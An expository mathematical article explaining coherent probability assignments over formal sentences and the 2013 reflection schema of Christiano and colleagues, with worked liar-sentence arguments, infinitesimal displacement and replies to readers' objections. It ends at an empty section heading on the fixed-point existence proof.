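# Probabilistic reflection: how a coherent probability assignment can trust its own probabilities

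## Probabilities for sentences, and sentences about probabilities

Probabilistic reflection, a topic in mathematical logic and probability theory, concerns functions that assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language. A formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has an exact grammar and exact rules of proof. If the language is rich enough, some of its sentences are about the function itself, for instance "the function gives the twin prime conjecture a probability above 0.9". The function has to assign a probability to that sentence too, and this probability may or may not fit the one it actually gives the conjecture.

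Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on the question at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the mathematics of AI safety. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (March 2013) announced their draft and described the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. Working out how wide the loophole is requires a definition of sensible probabilities for sentences, a way for sentences to refer to sentences, and the classical limits on what a theory can contain about itself.

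### Why give a mathematical sentence a probability?

Mathematicians have degrees of confidence in claims that nobody has proved. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), and *Logical Induction* asks how much more confident they should be. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a simpler example, the digit of π in position 10^100. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed.

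This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will output. They may not know the input, in which case they have to go and look. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, in which case they know everything relevant but haven't worked out the answer. Thinking harder helps only in the second case, which Garrabrant and colleagues call logical uncertainty.

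Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts that a calculation could settle. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, a long enough calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ given those axioms. The laws of probability make an implied sentence at least as probable as the sentence that implies it. So if φ is true, anyone who fully obeys those laws is at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2.

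Some open sentences are open only because nobody has finished the calculation, while others can never be settled from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory with a mechanically listable set of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. Functions that obey all the laws can differ only on these sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes such a function as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has thought forever, has proved everything provable, and has given consistent probabilities to whatever is left. No program can compute such a function, because that program could also separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

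This is a heavy idealization, but a useful one here. If a function with unlimited computing power behind it still runs into trouble over sentences about its own values, then lack of computing power isn't the source of the trouble. (Logical inductors, which are computable and improve their probabilities over time, come later.)

### The coherence conditions

Fix a theory T, meaning a consistent set of axioms together with everything they prove. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is the standard example. Write ⊤ for a trivially true sentence, ⊥ for a contradiction, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not". An assignment P gives each sentence φ a number P(φ) from 0 to 1. It is coherent if it meets three conditions, here in the form that Yuan uses:

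1. P(⊤) = 1.
2. If φ and ψ are provably equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
3. P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), for all φ and ψ.

"Provably" means provably in T. Since every theorem of T is provably equivalent to ⊤, every theorem gets probability 1. Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ∧ψ is provably equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ∧¬φ), which is at least P(φ).

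The second condition needs to be listed, even though it looks obvious. An early version of the 2013 draft left it out and required instead that contradictions get probability 0. Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a step-by-step commentary on the draft, tried to derive P(φ∧ψ) = P(ψ∧φ) from that version's conditions and could not. The second and third conditions together imply the rule about contradictions. Since ⊥ is equivalent to both ⊥∧ψ and ⊥∧¬ψ, they give P(⊥) = 2P(⊥), so P(⊥) = 0.

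Two sentences are enough to see how this works. Suppose T settles neither φ nor ψ and leaves all four combinations of them possible. Give each combination a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

| | ψ | ¬ψ |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ¬φ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

We can now find the probability of any sentence built from φ and ψ by adding the cells in which it is true. P(φ) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and P(ψ) is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. "φ or ψ" is true in three cells, so its probability is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. "If φ then ψ" is false only in the top right cell, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If T proved that φ implies ψ, that cell would have to be 0, and its 0.2 would have to move to other cells.

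The values P(φ) = 0.6, P(ψ) = 0.5 and P(φ∧ψ) = 0.55 are each possible alone, but they are incoherent together. The third condition requires P(ψ) = P(ψ∧φ) + P(ψ∧¬φ), so P(ψ∧¬φ) would have to be −0.05, and a probability cannot be negative. The fault can also be described in terms of money, as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti did for probability generally. If someone uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 when the sentence on them is true, a customer can buy a ticket on ψ for 0.50 and sell the trader a ticket on φ∧ψ for 0.55. The customer gains 0.05 at once and cannot lose it later, because the ticket on ψ pays out whenever the ticket on φ∧ψ does.

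### Coherent assignments as mixtures of complete theories

The four cells divide the possibilities according to two sentences. Dividing the possibilities according to every sentence of the language leads to complete theories. A complete theory here is a consistent set of sentences that includes T and contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic has many such completions, and they differ on sentences that the axioms leave unsettled.

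A probability measure over complete theories spreads a total weight of 1 among them so that the weights of non-overlapping sets add up, even for an infinite list of sets. Any such measure gives a coherent assignment if we let P(φ) be the total weight of the complete theories that contain φ. The third condition holds because the theories containing φ split into those that also contain ψ and those that also contain ¬ψ. The other two conditions are just as quick to check.

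The surprising half is the converse, that every coherent assignment arises in this way. Both papers by Garrabrant and his co-authors credit the result to Haim Gaifman's work of 1964. The proof in the *Walkthrough* builds a complete theory at random:

1. List all the sentences of the language and start with no commitments beyond T.
2. Go down the list. Where the commitments so far already settle a sentence, skip it.
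3. Otherwise add the sentence, with a chance equal to its probability given the commitments so far, or else add its negation.

The final set is complete, and with probability 1 it is consistent, because the procedure never takes a step that has probability 0. It also contains each sentence φ with chance P(φ). The probability of φ given the commitments so far starts at P(φ) and may change with each new commitment, but each step leaves it unchanged on average (a process with this property is a martingale). Once the procedure reaches φ itself, this probability is 0 or 1 from then on, so the chance that it ends at 1 must be P(φ). In the four-cell example, the procedure adds φ with chance 0.6, and then adds ψ with chance 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If it adds ¬φ instead, it then adds ψ with chance 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. The overall chance of adding ψ is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which equals P(ψ).

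Many statements of the theorem use models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold, instead of the complete theories used here. The difference is small, since every consistent theory has a model. Yuan describes coherent uncertainty about Peano arithmetic as uncertainty about which of its models is the true system of whole numbers.

A coherent P can give probability 1 to every instance of a general sentence and a lower probability to the general sentence itself. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". For each particular n, the axioms prove ψ(n) by a direct check, so a coherent P gives it probability 1. The general sentence "for every n, ψ(n)" states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem the axioms do not prove it, so a coherent P may give it 0.5, or even 0. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in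 *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, study two further requirements that coherence does not impose. The first, due to Gaifman, is that the probability of a general sentence equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold. The second is that every sentence true in some model of the axioms get a probability above 0, so that evidence could still raise it. No P can meet both requirements, because the first gives the consistency of Peano arithmetic probability 1, while the second gives its negation, which is also true in some model, a probability above 0.

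### The shape of the set of coherent assignments

An assignment corresponds to a point in a space with one coordinate for each sentence, ranging from 0 to 1. With two sentences the space would be a square, and with three it would be a cube. A formal language has infinitely many sentences, so the space is an infinite-dimensional cube, and the coherent assignments form a region inside it. The proof that self-referential assignments exist will use the fact that this region is convex and compact.

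The set of coherent assignments is convex, meaning that any mixture of two coherent assignments is also coherent. For example, an equal mixture of P and Q gives each sentence φ the value ½P(φ) + ½Q(φ). The coherence conditions are all equations between values or sums of values, and these still hold when the values are averaged. In terms of measures, the equal mixture amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to weight the complete theories as P does or as Q does. The assignments that use only the values 0 and 1 do not form a convex set, because an equal mixture of two that disagree about φ gives φ the value 0.5.

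The region of coherent assignments is compact because it is a closed part of the whole cube, which is compact. A sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, ... converges if, for each sentence separately, the values converge. The region is closed, which means that when coherent assignments converge, their limit is also coherent. This holds because each coherence condition involves at most three values, and an equation that holds all along the sequence holds in the limit. A set is compact (in a space of this kind) if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The cube is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and for a countable language we can prove this directly. From any sequence of assignments, we can choose a subsequence along which the values of the first sentence converge, then a subsequence of that one along which the values of the second also converge,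 and so on. We then form a new sequence from the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on. The values of every sentence converge along this diagonal sequence, so it converges to an assignment in the cube.

The region is also not empty. T is consistent, so it has at least one completion. Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in that completion and 0 to every other sentence gives a coherent assignment.

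### How a sentence can be about itself

So far the language has no way to refer to sentences or their probabilities. Gödel's method gives every symbol a number and combines the numbers for a string's symbols into a single code number. Suppose "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The string "0 = 0" can then be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and since a whole number splits into primes in only one way, one can recover the string from 90. Facts about strings, such as whether one is a proof of another, become facts about numbers, which the language of arithmetic can express. The notation 'φ', including the quotation marks, stands for the code number of φ.

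We next add to the language a symbol P that applies to code numbers. The expression P('φ') > 0.3 is then a sentence with its own code number and probability. Without quotation marks, P(φ) is the value that the assignment gives to φ, whereas P('φ') is an expression inside the language. Coherence does not make the two agree. A coherent assignment can have P(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to the sentence P('φ') = 1. The *Walkthrough* says that such a function "lies about itself". Connecting the symbol to the function takes an additional requirement, such as the reflection schema of Christiano and his colleagues.

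Self-reference itself comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), that is, any condition on a number x that the language can express, there is a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ A('G').

(↔ means "if and only if".) To build G, let d be the operation that takes the code number of a formula with a blank x, fills the blank with that number, and returns the code number of the result. Arithmetic can express d because it is a mechanical operation on codes. Let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), and let G be the sentence A(d('B')), which is B with its blank filled by its own code number, 'B'. Then d('B') is the code number of G, so G holds exactly if its own code number meets the condition A.

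Let A(x) be P(x) < 0.3. The lemma then gives a probabilistic liar, a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's 2013 post on the workshop result, phrases it as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Such sentences exist whatever axioms we choose, unless the theory is too weak for ordinary arithmetic.

### The limits that Tarski and Löb found

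Tarski applied the same construction to truth. A truth predicate would be a formula True(x) for which T proves

True('φ') ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of the language, including those that contain True. Let A(x) be "not True(x)". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬True('G'). The truth predicate, applied to G, gives True('G') ↔ G. Together they make True('G') equivalent to its own negation, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic to code its sentences therefore has no truth predicate for its own language.

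The usual ways to avoid the paradoxes have drawbacks. One is to set up a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the languages below it but none for itself. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but according to the *Walkthrough*, this leaves many interesting sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones. A third is to assign probabilities to sentences. This is more informative than calling them all "undefined", because a sentence that cannot consistently get probability 0 or 1 may still get 0.3.

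Unlike truth, provability can be defined within a theory, because a proof is a finite string, checking one is mechanical, and arithmetic can express the check. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves the sentence "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T already proves φ. The quoted sentence means that T is reliable about φ, so T can prove its own reliability only about sentences it already proves. If T proved its reliability about every φ, it would prove every sentence, including false ones, so no consistent theory can prove its own soundness in general. (When φ is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.) Löb's theorem appeared to prevent an AI from trusting a successor that relies on the same mathematics, and according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano's idea was meant to get around this obstacle.

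### Open and closed conditions

A condition on P(φ) is open if it excludes all its boundary values and closed if it includes them all. The condition P(φ) > 0.3 is open because it allows every value above 0.3 but not 0.3 itself, while P(φ) ≥ 0.3 is closed because it also allows 0.3. Likewise, 0.3 < P(φ) < 0.5 is open and 0.3 ≤ P(φ) ≤ 0.5 is closed. The exact statement P(φ) = 0.3 is also closed, since its one allowed value is its own boundary. The negation of an open condition is closed, and vice versa.

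The conditions P(φ) > 0.3 and P(φ) ≥ 0.3 behave differently under small errors. If P(φ) > 0.3, any small enough change in P(φ) leaves it above 0.3. For example, a value of 0.31 could shift by 0.005 either way and still satisfy the condition. Someone who could measure P(φ) to any finite accuracy, but never perfectly, would therefore eventually find out that the condition holds. But if P(φ) is exactly 0.3, then P(φ) ≥ 0.3 holds, and no such measurement can rule out a value slightly below 0.3. The two conditions also differ under limits. The values 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, ... all satisfy P(φ) > 0.3, but their limit, 0.3, satisfies only P(φ) ≥ 0.3.

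The probabilistic liar, G, lies on this boundary. It is equivalent to the open condition P('G') < 0.3, and its negation is equivalent to the closed condition P('G') ≥ 0.3, so G changes from true to false at P('G') = 0.3. A truth predicate can only assign true or false at that point, but a coherent P can give the sentence P('G') < 0.3 any probability from 0 to 1. This leaves open how accurately P can describe its own probabilities.

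## The reflection schema and closed conditions

Coherence alone does not guarantee that P is accurate about its own values, so a further condition must link the symbol P inside the language to the function P outside it. Ideally, P would assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own values. The probabilistic liar rules that out, but P can satisfy a slightly weaker condition that still makes it reliable about its own values in a surprisingly strong sense. P is called certain of a sentence if it assigns the sentence probability 1.

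### The demand for exact self-knowledge

The demand one would like to make is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) = 1.

The bounds a and b are rational because each must have a name in the language. The demand includes exact self-knowledge as a special case. If P(φ) = 0.3, setting a = b = 0.3 means that P must assign probability 1 to the statement P('φ') = 0.3.

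No coherent P can meet this demand. Let p be a rational number with 0 < p ≤ 1, and let G be a liar sentence that T proves equivalent to P('G') < p. There are two cases.

- If P(G) is below p, choose a rational number c that is at least P(G) but still below p. Then P(G) lies in [0, c], so P is certain that P('G') ≤ c. This implies P('G') < p, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
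- If P(G) is at least p, then P(G) lies in [p, 1], so P is certain that P('G') ≥ p. This is equivalent to the negation of G, so P(G) = 0, which is less than p.

The *Walkthrough* refutes a different strong demand, a biconditional with open intervals: a < P(φ) < b if and only if P is certain that a < P('φ') < b. The liar sentence G with p = 1 is enough to refute it. If P(G) < 1, then P is certain that P('G') < 1, which makes P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P is certain that P('G') < 1, and the right-to-left direction of the biconditional makes P(G) < 1.

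Exact self-knowledge can lead to inconsistency even if we require it only for probability 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1, in an axiom system with a rule that gives probability 1 to whatever the system proves. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ has probability 1, then by the principle so does "λ has probability 1", which is equivalent to ¬λ. But λ and ¬λ cannot both have probability 1, so the system proves that λ does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the system also proves λ, and the rule gives λ probability 1, which is a contradiction.

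### The schema with open intervals

The 2013 paper by Christiano and his colleagues makes the intervals open and keeps the arrow one-way. For every sentence φ of the language that includes the symbol P, and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

This is the reflection schema. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post with an impossibility result, calls it "outer" reflection, because it is a statement about P in the language we use to discuss P from outside. (Whether P can believe an "inner" version, written as a sentence of its own language, is a separate question that comes later.)

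Suppose P(φ) = 0.62. The schema makes P certain that P('φ') lies between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and within any other positive margin of 0.62. It never makes P certain that P('φ') is exactly 0.62. The bounds can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the schema also applies when P(φ) is 0 or 1. For example, if P(φ) = 1, then P(φ) lies between 0.999 and 2, so P is certain that P('φ') > 0.999.

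Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, splits the schema into two halves that are easier to work with:

- if P(φ) > a, then P(P('φ') > a) = 1;
- if P(φ) < a, then P(P('φ') < a) = 1.

The two forms are equivalent. The interval form implies each half if we set the other bound outside the range of probabilities, with an upper bound of 2 or a lower bound of −1. Conversely, a coherent P that is certain of two sentences is certain of their conjunction, so the two halves together imply the interval form.

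Under the schema, the liar argument rules out every value of P(G) except p. If P(G) < p, then P must assign probability 1 to P('G') < p, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) > p, then P must assign probability 1 to P('G') > p, so P(G) = 0, again a contradiction. If P(G) = p, the schema only requires P to assign probability 1 to P('G') lying in open intervals around p. Each interval contains numbers on both sides of p, so none of them settles whether P('G') < p, and the argument yields no contradiction.

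The closed-interval demand failed here because it also made P certain that P('G') ≥ p. Avoiding this contradiction does not show that some P satisfies the schema for all sentences at once. Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem, explained in the next section, to prove that such a P exists.

### Why positive probability is enough

The schema lets us infer, from facts about P, the probabilities P assigns to statements about itself. Self-trust follows by a short derivation from the contrapositive, which lets us infer facts about P from those probabilities.

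1. Suppose P(φ) lies outside the closed interval [a, b], and specifically that P(φ) < a.
2. By the schema, P is certain that P('φ') < a.
3. T proves that no number is both below a and at least a. So the sentence P('φ') < a contradicts the sentence a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b.
4. A coherent P gives probability 0 to anything that contradicts a sentence it is certain of. So P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) = 0.
5. If P(φ) > b instead, the same steps lead to the same result.

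So whenever P(φ) lies outside [a, b], P gives probability 0 to the sentence that puts it inside. Turned around,

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P assigns any positive probability to a closed condition, that condition is true. For example, if P assigns a probability of one in a million to "P('φ') is at least 0.9", then P(φ) is at least 0.9. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* called this the strangest thing about the schema. Ordinarily, a one-in-a-million chance of rain tomorrow is a good reason to expect no rain. But the schema makes P assign probability 0 to every false closed condition, so only true ones can have positive probability. As Maurmann puts it, P "can always trust its own judgments, at least about closed conditions".

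The contrapositive also implies the schema, so the two are equivalent. Suppose P(φ) > a. Then the closed condition P(φ) ≤ a is false, so by the contrapositive P assigns probability 0 to the sentence P('φ') ≤ a and probability 1 to its negation, P('φ') > a. The same argument works for upper bounds.

For all this, T needs only names for the rational numbers, the ordinary facts about their order, and a coding of its own sentences, so that the diagonal lemma applies.

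### Conditions on several sentences

Many interesting conditions involve more than one probability, such as "φ is at least as probable as ψ". The rule in the 2013 discussions covers one sentence at a time. The extension to several sentences here is derived from the schema, not taken from those discussions.

The actual probabilities of finitely many sentences φ₁, ..., φₙ are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a closed condition on them corresponds to a closed region C of that cube. Suppose the point lies outside C. Since C is closed, some open box with rational edges contains the point and does not touch C. By the schema, P assigns probability 1 to each statement that P('φᵢ') lies strictly between the two edges for its coordinate. Since P is coherent, it also assigns probability 1 to all n statements holding together, and so to the list of values lying in the box. If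 T can prove that the box misses C, then P assigns probability 0 to the sentence that puts the values in C. So if P assigns that sentence a positive probability, the condition is true.

For example, let P(φ) = 0.4 and P(ψ) = 0.5, and consider the false closed condition P(φ) ≥ P(ψ). The box can be 0.35 to 0.45 for φ and 0.45 to 0.55 for ψ. Inside it, the value for φ is below 0.45 and the value for ψ is above 0.45. T can prove this, so P gives probability 0 to P('φ') ≥ P('ψ').

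The requirement that T can prove that the box misses C is a real restriction. It causes no trouble for weak inequalities between polynomials with rational coefficients if T includes the usual axioms of real-number algebra, because Tarski showed that those axioms settle every question of this kind. It does cause trouble for the sentence "P('φ') ≥ 0.3, or Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" when T is Peano arithmetic with the extra vocabulary that the schema needs. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, this sentence is true exactly if P(φ) ≥ 0.3, which is a closed condition. But T cannot prove the consistency, so P may give the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic probability 0.5. Because of this error about arithmetic, P then gives the whole sentence probability at least 0.5, even if P(φ) is only 0.2 and the sentence is therefore false.

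The rule also extends to infinitely many closed conditions at once. Let c₁, c₂, c₃, ... be sentences that express such conditions, each about finitely many values of P and each simple enough for the argument above. P corresponds to a measure over complete theories. If this measure gives positive weight to the set of theories that contain every cₙ, then each cₙ has positive probability, so each is true and P meets all the conditions. A single general sentence can also express infinitely many conditions. For example, suppose a program generates a list of sentences, and P gives probability 0.01 to "every sentence on this list has probability at least 0.3". T proves that this general sentence implies each instance, so each instance has probability at least 0.01 and is therefore true, which means that every sentence on the list has probability at least 0.3.

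Every closed region of the infinite-dimensional cube of assignments is an intersection of closed conditions that each involve only finitely many sentences. This is because any point outside the region has an open box around it that avoids the region and restricts only finitely many coordinates. So the rule covers closed conditions on all of P, as long as the language can express them and T can prove the facts about boxes.

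### The 30% sentence

Now let p be 0.3, so that G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. The earlier argument gives P(G) = 0.3. Since P is coherent, it assigns probability 0.3 to the sentence P('G') < 0.3 and probability 0.7 to its negation, P('G') ≥ 0.3.

P(G) is exactly 0.3, so the open condition "P(G) is below 0.3" is false. But the sentence P('G') < 0.3 is provably equivalent to G, so P must also assign it probability 0.3. The closed condition "P(G) is at least 0.3" is true, but P assigns only 0.7 to the sentence P('G') ≥ 0.3, because that sentence is equivalent to the negation of G.

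P assigns probability 1 to P('G') being within any given margin of 0.3, however small. For example, it assigns probability 1 to P('G') > 0.2999 and to P('G') < 0.30001. It also assigns probability 1 to each sentence of the form P('G') > 0.3 − 1/n, where n is a positive whole number. An ordinary real number that satisfies all these inequalities must be at least 0.3, yet P assigns only 0.7 to the single sentence P('G') ≥ 0.3.

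An outside observer who sees only P's probability for a condition can draw the following conclusions about whether the condition is true:

| Probability P gives to the condition | If the condition is open | If the condition is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is false | Nothing follows |
| Strictly between 0 and 1 | It is false | It is true |
| 1 | Nothing follows | It is true |

The column for open conditions follows directly from the schema, under which every true open condition has probability 1. An open condition with a lower probability is therefore false. The column for closed conditions follows from the contrapositive.

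Suppose P assigns probability 0.4 to the sentence P('φ') < 0.3. This is an open condition with probability below 1, so it is false, and P(φ) is at least 0.3. The closed condition P('φ') ≤ 0.3 has probability at least 0.4, which is above 0, so it is true, and P(φ) is at most 0.3. Therefore P(φ) is exactly 0.3. However, P cannot assign probability 1 to the sentence P('φ') = 0.3, because it assigns 0.4 to a sentence that contradicts it.

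Nothing follows in two of the cells because of cases such as the liar with p = 1. G is then equivalent to P('G') < 1, and the only possible value is P(G) = 1. So P is certain that P('G') < 1, which is false, and gives probability 0 to the true closed condition P('G') ≥ 1. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* raised a version of this sentence as an objection, because P gives a falsehood probability 1. The reply was that P can be wrong about whether P(G) is exactly 1 or slightly less, and that nobody should expect it to behave well on exact statements. The error is still limited, because P is also certain that P('G') > 0.999999.

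### Values displaced by an infinitesimal

Suppose P(G) is exactly 0.3 and P assigns probability 0.3 to the sentence P('G') < 0.3. Then the complete theories containing that sentence have a total weight of 0.3. All of these theories, except a set of weight 0, also contain P('G') > 0.29, P('G') > 0.299, P('G') > 0.2999 and so on. No ordinary real number satisfies all of these inequalities together. There is still no contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and every finite selection is satisfied by some ordinary real number.

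Such theories describe a number system with infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay on infinitesimal degrees of truth, explains how nonstandard analysis makes sense of them by adding infinitesimals to the real numbers while preserving every first-order law (every law about individual numbers that can be stated in a standard formal language). In a theory that contains G, P('G') is 0.3 minus an infinitesimal. In the theories that make up the other 70%, it is either exactly 0.3 or infinitesimally above. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the value in all of these other theories as "a tiny bit over", although the schema does not determine how the 70% divides between the two cases.

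A comment under that post suggests picturing the function's value P(φ) as the standard part of the symbol's value P('φ'). Every number in the enlarged system that isn't infinitely large has a standard part, which is the one ordinary real number infinitely close to it. The comment also offers an intuition, described there as handwavy, in which an agent computes an endless sequence of approximations to P. If the approximations for G run 0.2, 0.29, 0.299 and so on, each is below 0.3, even though their limit is 0.3.

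For some sentences the displacement is unavoidable. Another reader considered a sentence Z equivalent to P('Z') = 0. If P(Z) were positive, it would be above 1/n for some n. P would then assign probability 1 to P('Z') > 1/n, which implies that Z is false, so P(Z) would be 0. Therefore P(Z) = 0, and P assigns probability 1 to P('Z') ≠ 0. By the schema, it also assigns probability 1 to −1/n < P('Z') < 1/n for every n. In almost every complete theory, then, the value of P('Z') is a nonzero infinitesimal, which is positive if T rules out negative probabilities.

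The same reader found an argument that P can never concentrate on a single complete theory. Slightly simplified, it combines an arbitrary sentence φ with a liar-like claim. Let φ have positive probability, and let p be a rational number between 0 and P(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ, and P('ψ') < p".

- If P(ψ) > p, then P is certain that P('ψ') > p. This makes ψ false, so P(ψ) = 0.
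- If P(ψ) < p, then P is certain that P('ψ') < p. This makes ψ equivalent to φ as far as P is concerned, so P(ψ) = P(φ), which is above p.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(ψ) = p. A sentence with probability 0.6 therefore splits into two parts with probability 0.3 each, depending on whether ψ holds. We can repeat this halving indefinitely, starting from a trivially true sentence, which has probability 1. Any complete theory falls into one of the halves each time, so its weight is at most 1/2ⁿ after n rounds and must therefore be 0. If P satisfies the schema, some sentences about P thus remain uncertain however much other information is added, although each of these uncertainties concerns only which side of a boundary an infinitesimal displacement falls on.

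### Truth-tellers and Löb's argument

The truth-teller, the liar's positive counterpart, is a sentence H equivalent to P('H') > a for some rational a between 0 and 1. Maurmann observes that the schema leaves three possible values for P(H). If P(H) > a, then P is certain that P('H') > a, so P(H) = 1. If P(H) < a, the same reasoning gives P(H) = 0. The third possibility is P(H) = a. Unlike the liar, H can have probability 0 or 1, and the schema does not determine which of the three values it takes.

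In classical logic, Löb's theorem implies that any sentence T proves equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. Maurmann tried to prove a probabilistic version and could not. The failed attempt is instructive because Löb's theorem seems at first to threaten the whole approach. By the theorem, a theory that proves its proofs of φ are reliable already proves φ. The contrapositive of the schema also expresses a kind of reliability, which raises the question of why a similar argument doesn't force P to be certain of everything.

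Let θ be any sentence, and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence L equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1". A Löb-style argument begins like this:

1. Suppose P(L) > 0. This is an open condition, so by the schema P is certain that P('L') > 0.
2. L and P('L') > 0 together imply P('θ') = 1. So P gives P('θ') = 1 at least as much probability as it gives L, which is more than 0.
3. P('θ') = 1 is a closed condition with positive probability, so it is true, and P(θ) = 1.

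This shows that if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is the relation between P's values that L describes. In Löb's original proof, the corresponding step gives the theory a proof of L. The theory can prove that this proof exists, and θ follows. The probabilistic argument can't continue in this way because the relation is equivalent to "P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1", which is a closed condition, and the schema makes P certain only of true open conditions. L can correctly describe P and still have probability 0. By steps 1 to 3, P(L) must be 0 if P(θ) < 1.

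Maurmann also tried other combinations of > and ≥, with small margins added, but none repaired the argument. Step 1 needs an open condition on P('L'). For P to assign L probability 1 at the end, however, the whole conditional must be open. Since a conditional contains the negation of its "if" part, the condition on P('L') would then have to be closed. This conflict does not arise in Löb's proof, because provability in the classical theorem has no distinction between open and closed conditions. P escapes Löb's argument only by assigning probability 0 to some truths about itself.

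### Is a one-way arrow enough?

When the draft of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* appeared in 2013, some readers thought the schema was too weak. One compared it with theories of truth that keep only half of Tarski's equivalence. Such a theory may allow the step from φ to True('φ') but not the step back, and then too many sentences count as true. The schema looks similar because it goes from P(φ) to the probabilities P assigns to statements about P(φ), with no explicit step back. The reader asked whether P could satisfy it trivially by assigning probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b.

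Christiano replied that coherence forbids this, because P cannot assign probability 1 both to P('φ') > a and to P('φ') < a. He added that the contrapositive supplies the missing inference from the probabilities P assigns to statements about P('φ') back to the value of P(φ). The reader then suggested that coherence might also support such an inference for open conditions, so that if P assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, then a < P(φ) < b. This fails at the endpoints, because P(φ) may equal a or b, so only a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b follows. The reader concluded that P assigns probability 1 to slightly more strict inequalities than are true. The reply was that P also assigns probability 1 to slightly fewer weak inequalities than are true, which allows the two to fit together without contradiction.

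Others still found the one-way arrow disappointing and asked whether closed intervals would do better. They were told that workshop participants had tried them a fair bit without success. The liar argument at the start of this section shows that the full closed-interval requirement cannot be met, with or without a reverse arrow. It does not rule out every improvement on the open schema, and one reader said the result would satisfy him only if nobody could do better. Christiano would also have preferred exact statements, but he considered the loss modest and remarked that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code.

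Another objection exposed a mistake in the draft. The main theorem required the schema only for sentences of the original language, which lacks the symbol P, and a reader noticed that this makes the theorem trivial. One can take any model of T, give each of these sentences probability 1 if it is true in the model and 0 otherwise, and interpret P as a table of these values. The schema then holds for every sentence it covers, but only because none of them contains P, so the result would be no more than the first step in Tarski's tower of languages.

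The fault was a typographical error. The schema should range over all sentences of the extended language, including those that contain P, and the draft's proof already established this stronger result. With the correction, an assignment that uses only the values 0 and 1 can no longer satisfy the schema, because the liar sentence with p = 0.5 must have probability 0.5.

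## Why such an assignment exists

The schema covers infinitely many sentences, and many of them refer to one another, so nobody can build a suitable P by choosing values one sentence at a time. Christiano and his colleagues instead defined an operation on assignments whose fixed points are exactly the assignments that satisfy the schema, and used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a fixed point exists.

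### From one assignment to a set of assignments

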